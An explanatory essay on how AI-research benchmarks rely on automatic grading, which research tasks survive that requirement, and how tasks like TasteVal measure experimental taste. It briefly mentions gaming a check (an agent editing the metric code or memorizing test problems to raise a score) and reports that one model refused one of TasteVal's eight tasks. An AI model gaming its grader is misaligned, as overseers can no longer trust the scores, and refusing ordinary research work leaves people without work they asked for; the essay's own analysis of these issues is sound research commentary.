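# Automatic grading in AI research benchmarks and the judgment-heavy work it leaves out

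## What does it mean for a research task to be automatically gradable?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring attempts at them. Over the past few years, companies, universities and non-profit groups have built benchmarks for AI research itself. The tasks come from the daily work of people who develop machine-learning systems, and an AI agent attempts them. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it write files, run programs and respond to the output. Much of the interest in these benchmarks comes from forecasting, because AI systems that could do AI research might speed up their own improvement. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, describes a comprehensive suite of such benchmarks as a leading indicator of this in its essay *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Most of these benchmarks use a program to decide whether an attempt succeeded,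 which suits some parts of research much better than others.

### One task from start to finish

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, is about as simple as such a task gets. An agent receives a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. It edits the program, runs the training, and a script reads off how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on. *AutoScientists* (2026), in which a team of agents worked on this task, gives the formula for the score:

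$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total nats}}{\ln 2 \cdot \text{total bytes}}$$

The model's error on each piece of text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, measured in nats. Dividing the summed error by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the length of the text in bytes keeps the score comparable between models that cut text into pieces of different sizes. A lower score is better. The unedited program scored 0.99476 bits per byte. The agents ran 75 experiments, none of which needed human judgment to grade, and kept seven changes. Some of these changes fitted more training steps into the 300 seconds, while others enlarged the model or made each step more effective.

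*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to a model that finds solar panels in images, and writes out the rule for keeping a change. Let $c_t$ be the current program, $\Delta_t$ the agent's edit and $m$ the score after an hour of training, with higher scores better. The edit stays if

$$m(c_t + \Delta_t) > m(c_t)$$

and otherwise the program goes back to $c_t$. A run that crashes counts as a rejection. Repeating this step is hill-climbing: changing a system again and again and keeping the changes that raise a fixed metric, where a metric is a number computed from a system's output that stands for how good the output is. The agent cannot edit the code that computes the metric, for the obvious reason that it could then raise the score without improving anything.

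Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and "grader" to mean the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. In Karpathy's task, the grader is the script that computes bits per byte.

A held-out test set is data that the agent cannot consult while it works. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research task as four objects, $(\mathcal{M}_0, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}_{dev}, \mathcal{E}_{test})$: the starting material, the objective, and two evaluators that apply the same objective to different data. The agent may consult the development evaluator as often as it likes, but after enough attempts on the same data, some edits will raise the score by fitting peculiarities of that data. The test evaluator therefore measures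 whether the gain carries over to other data. By this standard, the score that steers Karpathy's loop is a development score, even though the model never trained on the text used to compute it.

Benchmark builders also want a human baseline, which is either a skilled person's result on the task or the best published human result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged roughly 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These are a company's figures for its own products, but outsiders can at least use the human baseline to judge how large a 52-fold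 speed-up is.

A task is automatically gradable if a program can decide cheaply, quickly and with little noise whether an attempt succeeded. Some of the noise comes from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Running the same program with a different seed gives a slightly different score, and if these differences are larger than the gain from a good idea, the metric cannot identify that idea. Anthropic's guide adds the condition that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. This condition applies before anyone writes a script, since a script can only encode one side's opinion when experts disagree.

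### From test suites to expert opinion

Metrics and test suites are the most mechanical graders. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a fairly elaborate example, takes the code that accompanies research papers, deletes each paper's contribution, and has agents work on what remains. The deleted code sets the bar for passing, and the evaluator and its held-out tests stay private. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, passed 58% of its runs on the 48 tasks, and no agent passed on any run of 16 of the tasks.

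A task can also be graded by comparing the agent's output with a stored reference answer. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent must build a system that solves mathematical word problems. The agent receives the test questions without the answers and submits a file of predictions, which a script compares with the stored answers. The best published accuracy, 0.942, serves as the human baseline. This works because an arithmetic word problem has one right answer. The method works poorly when many answers are acceptable, and Anthropic's guide lists brittleness towards valid variations as a weakness of code-based graders generally.

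A task such as "write a good paper" has no right answer that can be stored and checked against. Benchmark builders often grade such tasks with a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each marked separately, and use an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's work, to do the marking. On the benchmark MLR-Bench, agents propose an idea and write a full paper about it, and language models score the paper for qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents research directions that no one has yet pursued and grades the results by breaking an author's criteria into small questions.

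In the last kind of grading, a specialist reads the work and forms a view of it. Conference peer review works this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced another example, shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the research question of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

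In the strict sense, a research task is automatically gradable if a program can score an attempt without human judgment, using a test suite, a metric or a stored answer. The term is sometimes extended to tasks graded by AI judges. Kirgis and colleagues list MLR-Bench, which uses an AI judge, among the automatically verifiable evaluations, presumably because no person marks the papers. But an AI judge's verdict is still a matter of judgment, and Anthropic's guide recommends calibrating such judges frequently against human experts. A script that counts correct answers doesn't need this calibration.

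A more mechanical grader is not necessarily a more trustworthy one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by whether passing entails that the claim is true, and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Software that verifies formal proofs ranks first, executable tests second, human experts sixth, and a language model's own judgment last. So an AI judge is similar to a script in price and convenience but ranks below a human expert in trustworthiness. Executable tests rank below formal proofs because a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism.

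### Why builders prefer a script

Researchers use automatic grading mostly because it saves money and time. Lupidi and colleagues ran each of 14 agents at least ten times on each of 20 tasks, for a total of at least 2,800 runs. A script can grade them for almost no money, while a specialist who spent an hour on each run would need well over a working year. Kirgis and colleagues used specialists and could study only two papers, because careful grading takes days of work by people who know the exact question. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few that people grade well by hand. Speed also matters in a hill-climbing loop because the agent needs a grade after every experiment, so Karpathy's task would be unworkable with a grader who took a week.

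A script also gives the same output the same score next year and in someone else's laboratory, so a new model can go on the same scale as an old one. Lupidi and colleagues go further and put tasks with different metrics on one scale. Their normalized score is

$$\text{NS} = \frac{\phi(s) - \phi(s_{min})}{\phi(s_{sota}) - \phi(s_{min})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{opt}|$$

where $s$ is the agent's score, $s_{min}$ the worst score in the experiment, $s_{sota}$ the best published result and $s_{opt}$ a perfect score. The logarithm makes a step from 0.9 to 0.99 count as much as a step from 0.99 to 0.999, as each cuts the distance to perfection tenfold. If the worst attempt at the word problems had an accuracy of 0.50, an agent with 0.90 would get about 0.75 of the way to the published record. No such arithmetic is possible with a referee's remark that the work is promising but thin.

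Another reason for automatic grading is distrust of the alternatives. Lupidi and colleagues cite the "reviewing crisis" in machine learning as a reason for relying on benchmarks, and the crisis is real. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. AI reviewers are not clearly more reliable, since, as *Into the Unknown* points out, a paper can read as sound even when its experiments were not carried out as described.

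*Into the Unknown* observes that research benchmarks usually grade against an "anchor", which exists because a human has already done the work, such as publishing the record accuracy or writing the code that *FrontierCS 2* deletes. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats easy grading as one of four features of the classic benchmark, along with text-only tasks, short time horizons and human experts outperforming AI, and proposes that builders give up at least one of them.

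### Where a script could decide, and where people do

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its development moves roughly from ideas to small experiments, then to a large training run and a launch, though developers often return to earlier stages.

| Stage | What a script could decide | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Very little, beyond whether a proposal fits the computing budget | Which problem matters and what to try next |
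| Small experiments | Whether the code runs, how fast, and with what score on held-out data | What to measure and what to compare it with |
| Interpretation | Whether a gain is larger than the spread between seeds | Whether the result is real, why it came about, when to give up on a line of work |
| Scale-up | Whether the error falls on schedule and the machines keep working | Which changes to stake an expensive run on, and whether to stop it |
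| Launch | Scores on tests of capability and safety | Whether the balance of usefulness, risk, cost and timing justifies release |

Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, similarly distinguishes engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing which ideas to try next). It says humans still have an advantage in picking worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to abandon an approach. Researchers call this skill research taste. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM*, a LessWrong forum post, defines it as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher in decisions "without an obvious way to find the right answer". That definition also closely describes the work that a script cannot grade.

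One Anthropic project shows which research work can be graded automatically and which still needs human judgment. AI agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and they also had to judge how much the 97% meant, since the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

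Ordinary use looks much the same. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that in a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. People may currently do most of the planning because they are better at it, or because the goals are theirs.

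### The argument, and a stronger claim that it does not support

Work whose success is ambiguous, comes to light only after a long delay, or consists in balancing several goals with no agreed weights is judgment-heavy work. With that term the case against reading benchmark scores as measures of research ability is short:

1. A benchmark needs a check on success that its builders can afford to apply to every attempt and that gives steady results.
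2. Judgment-heavy work is part of AI research, and it seldom allows such a check.
3. Builders therefore tend to drop this work or rewrite it until a check exists, so it takes up less room in benchmarks than in research.
4. Benchmark scores therefore mostly describe how well AI systems do the gradable remainder.

Benchmarks need inexpensive checks for practical reasons, not logical ones. Shadow evaluations do without them, so judgment-heavy work is scarce in benchmarks but not absent. Examples of such work from Kirgis and colleagues are choosing a set of candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in workplaces generally may disagree about whether a finished task was done well, and that employers struggle to judge human workers for the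 same reason.

Lupidi and colleagues would probably resist the conclusion. They present their tasks as covering the whole research cycle, including idea generation and analysis, because the agent starts with no baseline code and has to find its own method. They are partly right, since an agent with bad ideas will end up with a bad score, so the final metric does test judgment indirectly. But it only tests judgment about how to reach a target, because somebody else picked the target, the dataset and the metric before the agent started. The agent also isn't penalized if it gets a good score but misunderstands why.

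Scores on gradable tasks don't directly show whether AI systems are good or bad at judgment-heavy work. They might predict it quite well if the two abilities rise together, but we would need trials of that work to find out. In the shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors rejected both of the resulting papers. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Anthropic got a more favorable result at 129 points in real research sessions, where its best model proposed a better next step than the researcher's own 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those points because the researcher had taken a detour there, and another copy of Claude did the judging.

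## How does the requirement remove or rewrite research tasks?

Benchmark builders usually start from published papers or public leaderboards and turn some of that material into tasks that a script can score. This process leaves out much of the original work, and the tasks that remain are often narrower than the problems the researchers faced.

Suppose a team changes its data mix (the proportions of web text, code, textbooks and other sources in a model's training data), and the new model reasons worse than the old one. The team asks a researcher to find out why and decide what to do. This task is a natural candidate for a benchmark of AI research because people who develop language models often face such questions.

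### What happens to a candidate task

The builder first has to state the goal, but this request contains several. The new mix was presumably meant to improve something, such as the model's code, and the team hasn't agreed how much worse reasoning it would accept in return. The builder can pick one goal, invent weights or drop the candidate task. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns five conference papers into tasks with 39 sub-tasks in total, and makes one sub-task in each task primary. If that sub-task has several metrics, the main score is their plain average, which amounts to deciding that they matter equally.

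The next step is to find a scorer, and tasks that fail here are usually rejected for ambiguity. For example, there is no stored answer to why a data mix hurts reasoning, and two competent researchers could defend different explanations. Garikaparthi and colleagues had GPT-5 read 1,387 papers and fill in a form about each one, including whether its evaluation was objective. Their instructions ruled out surveys, position papers, analyses, papers aimed at understanding, and proofs. A paper explaining why a data mix hurts reasoning would fail as an analysis. They excluded this work deliberately because judging its success is subjective and often takes an expert, which is hard to do at scale. Software can reliably check formal proofs, but most machine-learning papers give their proofs in prose, which takes a human reader. What fails at this step therefore depends partly on which checkers exist.

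The builder then checks how much accuracy varies between seeds. If the new mix lowers accuracy by one point and two seeds also differ by one point, a script can't be used to determine whether a remedy worked or the gain was luck. Garikaparthi and colleagues dropped some papers whose best method beat the baseline by only one or two points, partly to avoid ambiguous cases. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it also excludes small improvements that are real.

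Benchmark builders who check running time reject tasks that take too long to show a result. For example, the harm from a data mix may appear only in a large model after weeks of training. ResearchGym allows 12 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), and Garikaparthi and colleagues excluded papers whose experiments fitted on a small GPU but took days. They describe six papers rejected late in the process. Five exceeded the limits on computing or running time, and the sixth measured speed and memory use on a particular device. None of the six was rejected because experts might disagree about success, probably because the researchers had already used the form to remove such papers.

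Finally, the builder confirms that a person can make progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, had people complete every task at least once. For its shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR wrote 71 questions and kept 66, dropping those that more than one test-taker failed. When the question is which of four files probably contains a password, repeated failure suggests bad wording. But the same rule would also remove a question on which competent people disagree. The data-mix request would also have trouble passing this check, because an honest investigation might find no clear cause and no good remedy.

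Published accounts of these steps report only some of the rejections. The table covers ResearchGym, AIRS-Bench (Lupidi and colleagues) and EXP-Bench, which Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) built from papers at two leading conferences.

| Benchmark | Starting pool | After screening | Final benchmark | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | 1,387 papers | 90 papers | 5 tasks | How many papers each criterion removed |
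| AIRS-Bench | Leaderboard entries, number not given | About 100 tasks | 20 tasks | How many entries failed the early checks |
| EXP-Bench | Conference papers, number not given | Not given | 461 tasks from 51 papers | Rejections at every stage |

ResearchGym's first screening kept about 6% of the papers. It rejected papers that lacked an objective score, as well as those that lacked public code or data or needed too much GPU memory. The cut from 90 to five also reflected a preference for a few deep tasks over many shallow ones. So the figures don't show how many papers would have been kept if Garikaparthi and colleagues had been willing to pay for expert graders.

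Counting the tasks rejected from AIRS-Bench would understate how much the requirement removes. Lupidi and colleagues cut 100 tasks to 20 to save GPU time, choosing the 20 on which agents' average scores and rankings came closest to those on the full set. All 100 were already gradable because the starting list came from Papers with Code, a website that recorded the best published results on named datasets. Work without a metric can't be placed on a leaderboard, so judgment-heavy work was missing before the builders rejected anything.

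Kon and colleagues favored papers with many citations and popular code. They used language models to help extract experiments, then ran the code in a clean environment and compared its output with the paper's results. When a run failed, they sent the task back for repair, which makes rejections harder to count.

### How the surviving tasks change

A builder who wants to keep the data-mix request can rewrite it: starting from a model trained on the new mix, raise this reasoning score as far as possible within 24 hours on one GPU. A script can grade that. But the builder has now made several decisions that were part of the researcher's job:

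- The drop in reasoning is real and worth a day of work.
- This particular set of problems stands for reasoning in general.
- The remedy is to improve the new model, so returning to the old mix or accepting the loss is no longer an answer.
- Whatever the new mix improved counts for nothing.
- The work ends after 24 hours, whether or not the evidence is good enough to act on.
- Nobody needs an explanation.

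The rewritten task may be difficult, and a high score would be evidence of engineering skill. But an agent could earn that score by training the model on thousands of similar problems, and the team would still not know why the mix did harm or whether to use it for the next model.

Published benchmarks contain many tasks of this kind. One of the seven research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, which METR uses, is to turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into an effective chatbot. The score is how often Llama-3 8B, another language model, picks the chatbot's replies over those of two fixed rivals. One AIRS-Bench task uses questions that call for long explanations in plain language. Its metric, ROUGE-1, counts the words that an answer shares with a stored one, so a clear explanation in different words gets a low score. In both cases, the builder replaced a quality that people would argue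 about with a number that is easy to compute but only loosely related to it.

ResearchGym leaves more of the research to the agent. Its builders delete a paper's new method from the code and check that restoring it reproduces the published scores. The agent then receives the paper's table of results, with the rows for the paper's own method removed and an empty row labeled "Your Method". It can fill that row using any method, but the table already fixes the datasets and metrics, as in AIRS-Bench, and the baselines for comparison. An agent running GPT-5 (since overtaken by newer models) improved on those baselines in only one of 15 runs.

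In EXP-Bench, the agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and code with some files hidden. It designs the experiment, writes and runs it, and draws a conclusion. The published paper behind each task supplies the answer key for every stage. Kon and colleagues split the tasks into 12,737 separately graded subtasks, about 28 per task, so the grading covers planning and interpretation, which a single metric would not measure. However, an AI judge does most of the grading, so EXP-Bench is only partly automatic in the strict sense. The judge also compares the agent's design with the paper's, so an agent can lose marks for designing a different but equally sound experiment.

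In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR acknowledges this effect in its own tasks, where code determines every final score. Automatic scoring tends to make the tasks less open-ended, such as by limiting the form a solution can take, and to leave less "need for sensible value judgments". A script needs the output to be in a predetermined place and form. The AIRS-Bench task on mathematical word problems, for example, accepts a file with exactly 300 rows and one column. An agent that concluded the dataset was faulty would have nowhere to report it.

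METR also designed its tasks as separate units of work, which usually need much less background knowledge than a task in the middle of a larger project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic, citing the statement on automatic scoring among other differences. METR found that agents scored lower on its messier tasks than on its less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

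### Training depends on the same kind of task

AI companies also use automatic graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a check such as a test suite or a stored answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the reward for a mathematical problem as

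$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the model's response, $\text{ans}(y)$ the final answer in that response and $a(x)$ the stored answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise.

Tasks for agents need more preparation. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires a fixed starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$, an example of a finished state $\mathcal{E}^*$ and a program $R$ that checks the state of the computer, such that

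$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

The check must fail before the agent starts and pass once the work is complete. The original data-mix request can't meet this requirement because nobody can specify the finished state in advance. The rewritten version can, because it defines completion as reaching a target score. But a check can meet both conditions and still misrepresent the instruction, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage that tests and repairs the checking programs. In the data-mix task, for example, a program that checks only for the target score would also pass a model that had memorized the test problems.

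These conditions are nearly the same as those for a benchmark task, and benchmark builders know that their tasks can also be used for training. Kon and colleagues suggest that their method of extracting tasks could supply training data at scale. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that environments like theirs are commonly used for training, although they consider their own tasks too hard for training experiments for now.

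If companies train models mainly on gradable tasks and benchmarks contain mainly gradable tasks, scores could rise faster than overall research ability, even if nobody trains on the benchmarks themselves. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the connection in a comment on METR's data, describing automatically scorable tasks as "a domain where RL works best" (RL is reinforcement learning). *RLPR* (2025) likewise treats the need for robust checkers as a restriction on this kind of training. It proposes removing the checking program and using the probability that the model gives to a reference answer as the reward. Somebody still has to supply the reference answer, though, and a decision about what to do with a data mix may not have one.

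How much this matters depends on transfer, or how much training on checkable problems also improves work that no program can check. Yin and colleagues tested this with small language models. In their main experiment, they trained copies of one four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training algorithm and varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies learned from math problems with stored answers, and others from open-ended chat prompts, with each whole response scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size trained on 46 times as many prompts, which covered many subjects and all had checkable answers.

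| Training | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math problems, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner, answer check | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The math and code columns give the percentage of problems solved. The chat columns give the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a fixed competitor's.

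Training on math with only an answer check raised the Arena-Hard score by 38 points, about 70% of the gain from training directly on chat. On AlpacaEval 2, it produced about 45% of the gain from chat training. This suggests that verifiable rewards also teach skills that can't be verified. But the benefit seems to level off, since General-Reasoner did hardly any better on chat with far more data. The copy trained on chat prompts also nearly matched the math-trained copy at math, although it never saw a stored answer, so most of the improvement in math didn't require an answer check.

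The gap on chat could partly reflect how Yin and colleagues measured it. The reward model and the AI judges both estimate what people like in a reply, so training with the reward model may also raise the judges' scores. Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, and a gap of 77.0 to 62.8 remained, so those two features alone don't explain it. What any of these results imply for research is less clear, because the models were small and answered single prompts, and writing a pleasant, well-organized reply is quite different from making a good decision about a training run.

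The success of the reward model suggests that companies can avoid the need for a script by training on human preferences. People can compare two chat replies in about a minute. But comparing two plans for the data mix would take an experienced researcher much longer, and they might not know which was better until someone had tried both.

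## Why is the choice of what to try next hard to score?

In the data-mix example, nobody yet knows why the new mix made the model reason worse. The researcher could retrain a small model with half the code, search the new data for duplicated pages, or check whether the reasoning test is faulty, but has time for only one of these before the team meets again. Choosing well among such options is a large part of research taste, but no script can grade the choice when the researcher makes it.

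One reason is delay. The effect of a change may appear only in a much larger model, and if the choice is between whole lines of work, it may take months to tell whether the chosen one was worth pursuing. By then, many later decisions will also have affected the outcome.

The other reason is that the researcher sees the result of only one option. Suppose that each option $a$ in a set $A$ has some value $V(a)$. The quality of a choice depends on how much better the best option would have been, a difference that decision theorists call regret:

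$$\text{regret}(a) = \max_{b \in A} V(b) - V(a)$$

Suppose two teams each finish a project worth 5 points. The first team's other options were worth 1 and 2, so it chose perfectly. The second team chose badly because it passed over a project worth 20, but the two teams' results look the same. Nobody ran the project worth 20, so nobody knows its value. The set $A$ also leaves out any option that nobody thought of.

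Benchmark builders have used three substitutes for $V$: measured experimental results, expert opinion, and the later reception of published work.

### Measuring the result of a whole series of choices

Most benchmarks mix the choice of experiments with programming skill, so an agent with a good idea and buggy code looks the same as one with a bad idea. To test the choice separately, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score.

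Each of their eight tasks had to meet six criteria:

- **Uncontaminated:** there is no solution online, and simply copying the solution to a similar problem doesn't earn a high score.
- **Saturation-resistant:** the best achievable score lies far beyond what an expert reaches, so there is room to measure better models.
- **Realistic:** the task resembles work that people do when they develop frontier models.
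- **Continuous:** the score is a number on a scale, not a pass or a fail.
- **Non-trivial expert scores:** within 40 hours on one H100, a GPU common in data centers, an expert can do far better than a naive first solution.
- **Diverse:** together, the tasks cover a range of topics, from selecting training data to making models resist hostile prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but they published one they had decided not to use. The researcher selects 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about five billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages, to train a small model. The score is the model's average error on clean text, with every language counting equally. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, but the pool contains only about 12 million tokens of Zulu. The researcher could repeat the Zulu pages four or five times,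 give some of Zulu's share to other languages, or concentrate on removing menus and spam. These are real research choices, and a script can measure which lowers the error, but that error was set as the target in advance.

The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The Researcher receives its scores on validation data, but not the code or the scores on held-out test data that decide its final result. Before each description reaches the Coder, another language model checks that the Researcher has made the research decisions itself and left the programming to the Coder.

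Each run ends after 40 GPU hours or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. Time it spends thinking while the GPU is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature. The experts then worked with the same Coder and budgets, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

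### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times less computing the AI researcher needs than the expert to reach the same score $s$:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needs to reach } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needs to reach } s}$$

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so $s$ is the weaker run's final score, and that run counts as having needed its whole budget to reach it. Suppose the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score of 1, and the model first reaches 1 after 20 hours. The compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model then improves to 1.5 by the end of its budget, the compute multiplier is still 2. The performance multiplier, which compares only the final scores, would be 1.5.

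For weak models, the multiplier is below 1. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of the 40-hour budget, or a little under three hours, to match what o1 achieved in the full 40. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers geometrically over runs and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a quarter on another average to 1. Direct comparison with an expert works badly for models far above or below expert level, so they also use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points and convert the results to human units.

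This method avoids both obstacles, because the result arrives within the run and the experts' attempts show where some other series of choices would have led. But the score is for the whole series, so a good score doesn't show which experiments were good choices. There may also be a far better series that neither the model nor the experts tried.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per model on each task. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight. Opus 5.5 is probably better than the experts at this kind of problem, but how much better is quite uncertain.

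The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier shows no such acceleration and has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Understanding how the two measures can diverge is useful because forecasters will be tempted to use the three-month figure.

Suppose an expert's score is 0.98 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, because the easy improvements came early. A model that always scores 0.02 higher reaches 1.00 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its compute multiplier is 2. Its final score is 1.02, only 2% better than the expert's. When progress slows towards the end of a run, a small gain in quality can produce a large gain in the multiplier. This may explain part of the difference between the two trends. A laboratory short of compute would still value the saved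 hours, but the three-month figure doesn't mean that the models' solutions are becoming twice as good every three months.

There is also some evidence that the models could have done better. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, it started to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its computing efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved.

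### What the models chose to try

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the submissions were by having another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. A Tuned submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings. A Composed submission combines published components in a new way, and a Modified one changes the structure of at least one component. An Invented submission has at least one structural component that isn't in the literature.

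None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of roughly 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed ones. The experts' own submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so none of those was Invented either. Adapting known methods may simply be more sensible with a set problem and 40 GPU hours. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models are less original than people, and stronger evidence that these tasks don't call for invention.

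The models and the experts differed in other ways. Older models often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. Claude Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts were also better at deciding whether a gain was significant.

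A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately. They gave models 1,173 experiments from four tasks, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked for the next validation score. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Guessing that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment with a new seed changes its score. Models have closed about half of the gap between the two, so they can predict a fair amount before using any GPU time, at least about the next score in a series.

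### Whether this counts as taste

*TastyBench* divides research taste into a strategic part, "picking what mountain to climb on", and a tactical part, "choosing how to climb the mountain". TasteVal covers only the tactical part, since every task comes with its problem and its metric. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they "do not measure significant aspects of taste, such as picking problems worth solving", so they call what they measure "experimental research taste".

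This qualification is easy to leave out. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, summarize the result as a claim about AI's "ability to self-direct research", which is broader than anything the tasks test. Their reservation is instead that the result comes from "the much cleaner field of AI R&D", and they wanted to know whether it would hold in a messier field.

Fast feedback is a more serious problem. Scoring a submission usually takes under ten minutes and adds little noise, so a Researcher can make progress by trying things and keeping what works. Someone whose next result is six months away gets very few trials and has to choose them well. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that fast scoring may make the models look better than they would in frontier development, where experiments also need far more than one GPU. They describe the progress so far as "shallow and moderate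 optimization", meaning that models have improved at tuning settings and adapting known methods.

TasteVal's budget does penalize careless trial and error. Scoring is quick, but each experiment requires training a model first, so every failure uses up some of the 40 hours. Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to distort the result either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the metric on four of the tasks. TasteVal therefore probably does measure how efficiently a model experiments, which is a valuable skill. But its tasks are too short to show whether models with that skill would also choose well when results take months.

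### Running the options not taken

TasteVal scores whole runs. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) examines single decisions in a setting where researchers can find out what the rejected options would have achieved.

One study used an agent that works on AIRS-Bench tasks and keeps a tree of the solutions it has tried. At each step, the agent writes 15 possible changes to its best solution so far. A language model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. In one version, the language model reads the candidates' plans and code and the scores of earlier solutions. In another, it can also run small pilot experiments before deciding, as a human researcher might.

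To find out how much better the choices could have been, Foster and colleagues built an "oracle" that runs all 15 candidates and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Only the chosen candidate's running time counts towards the 24-hour limit.

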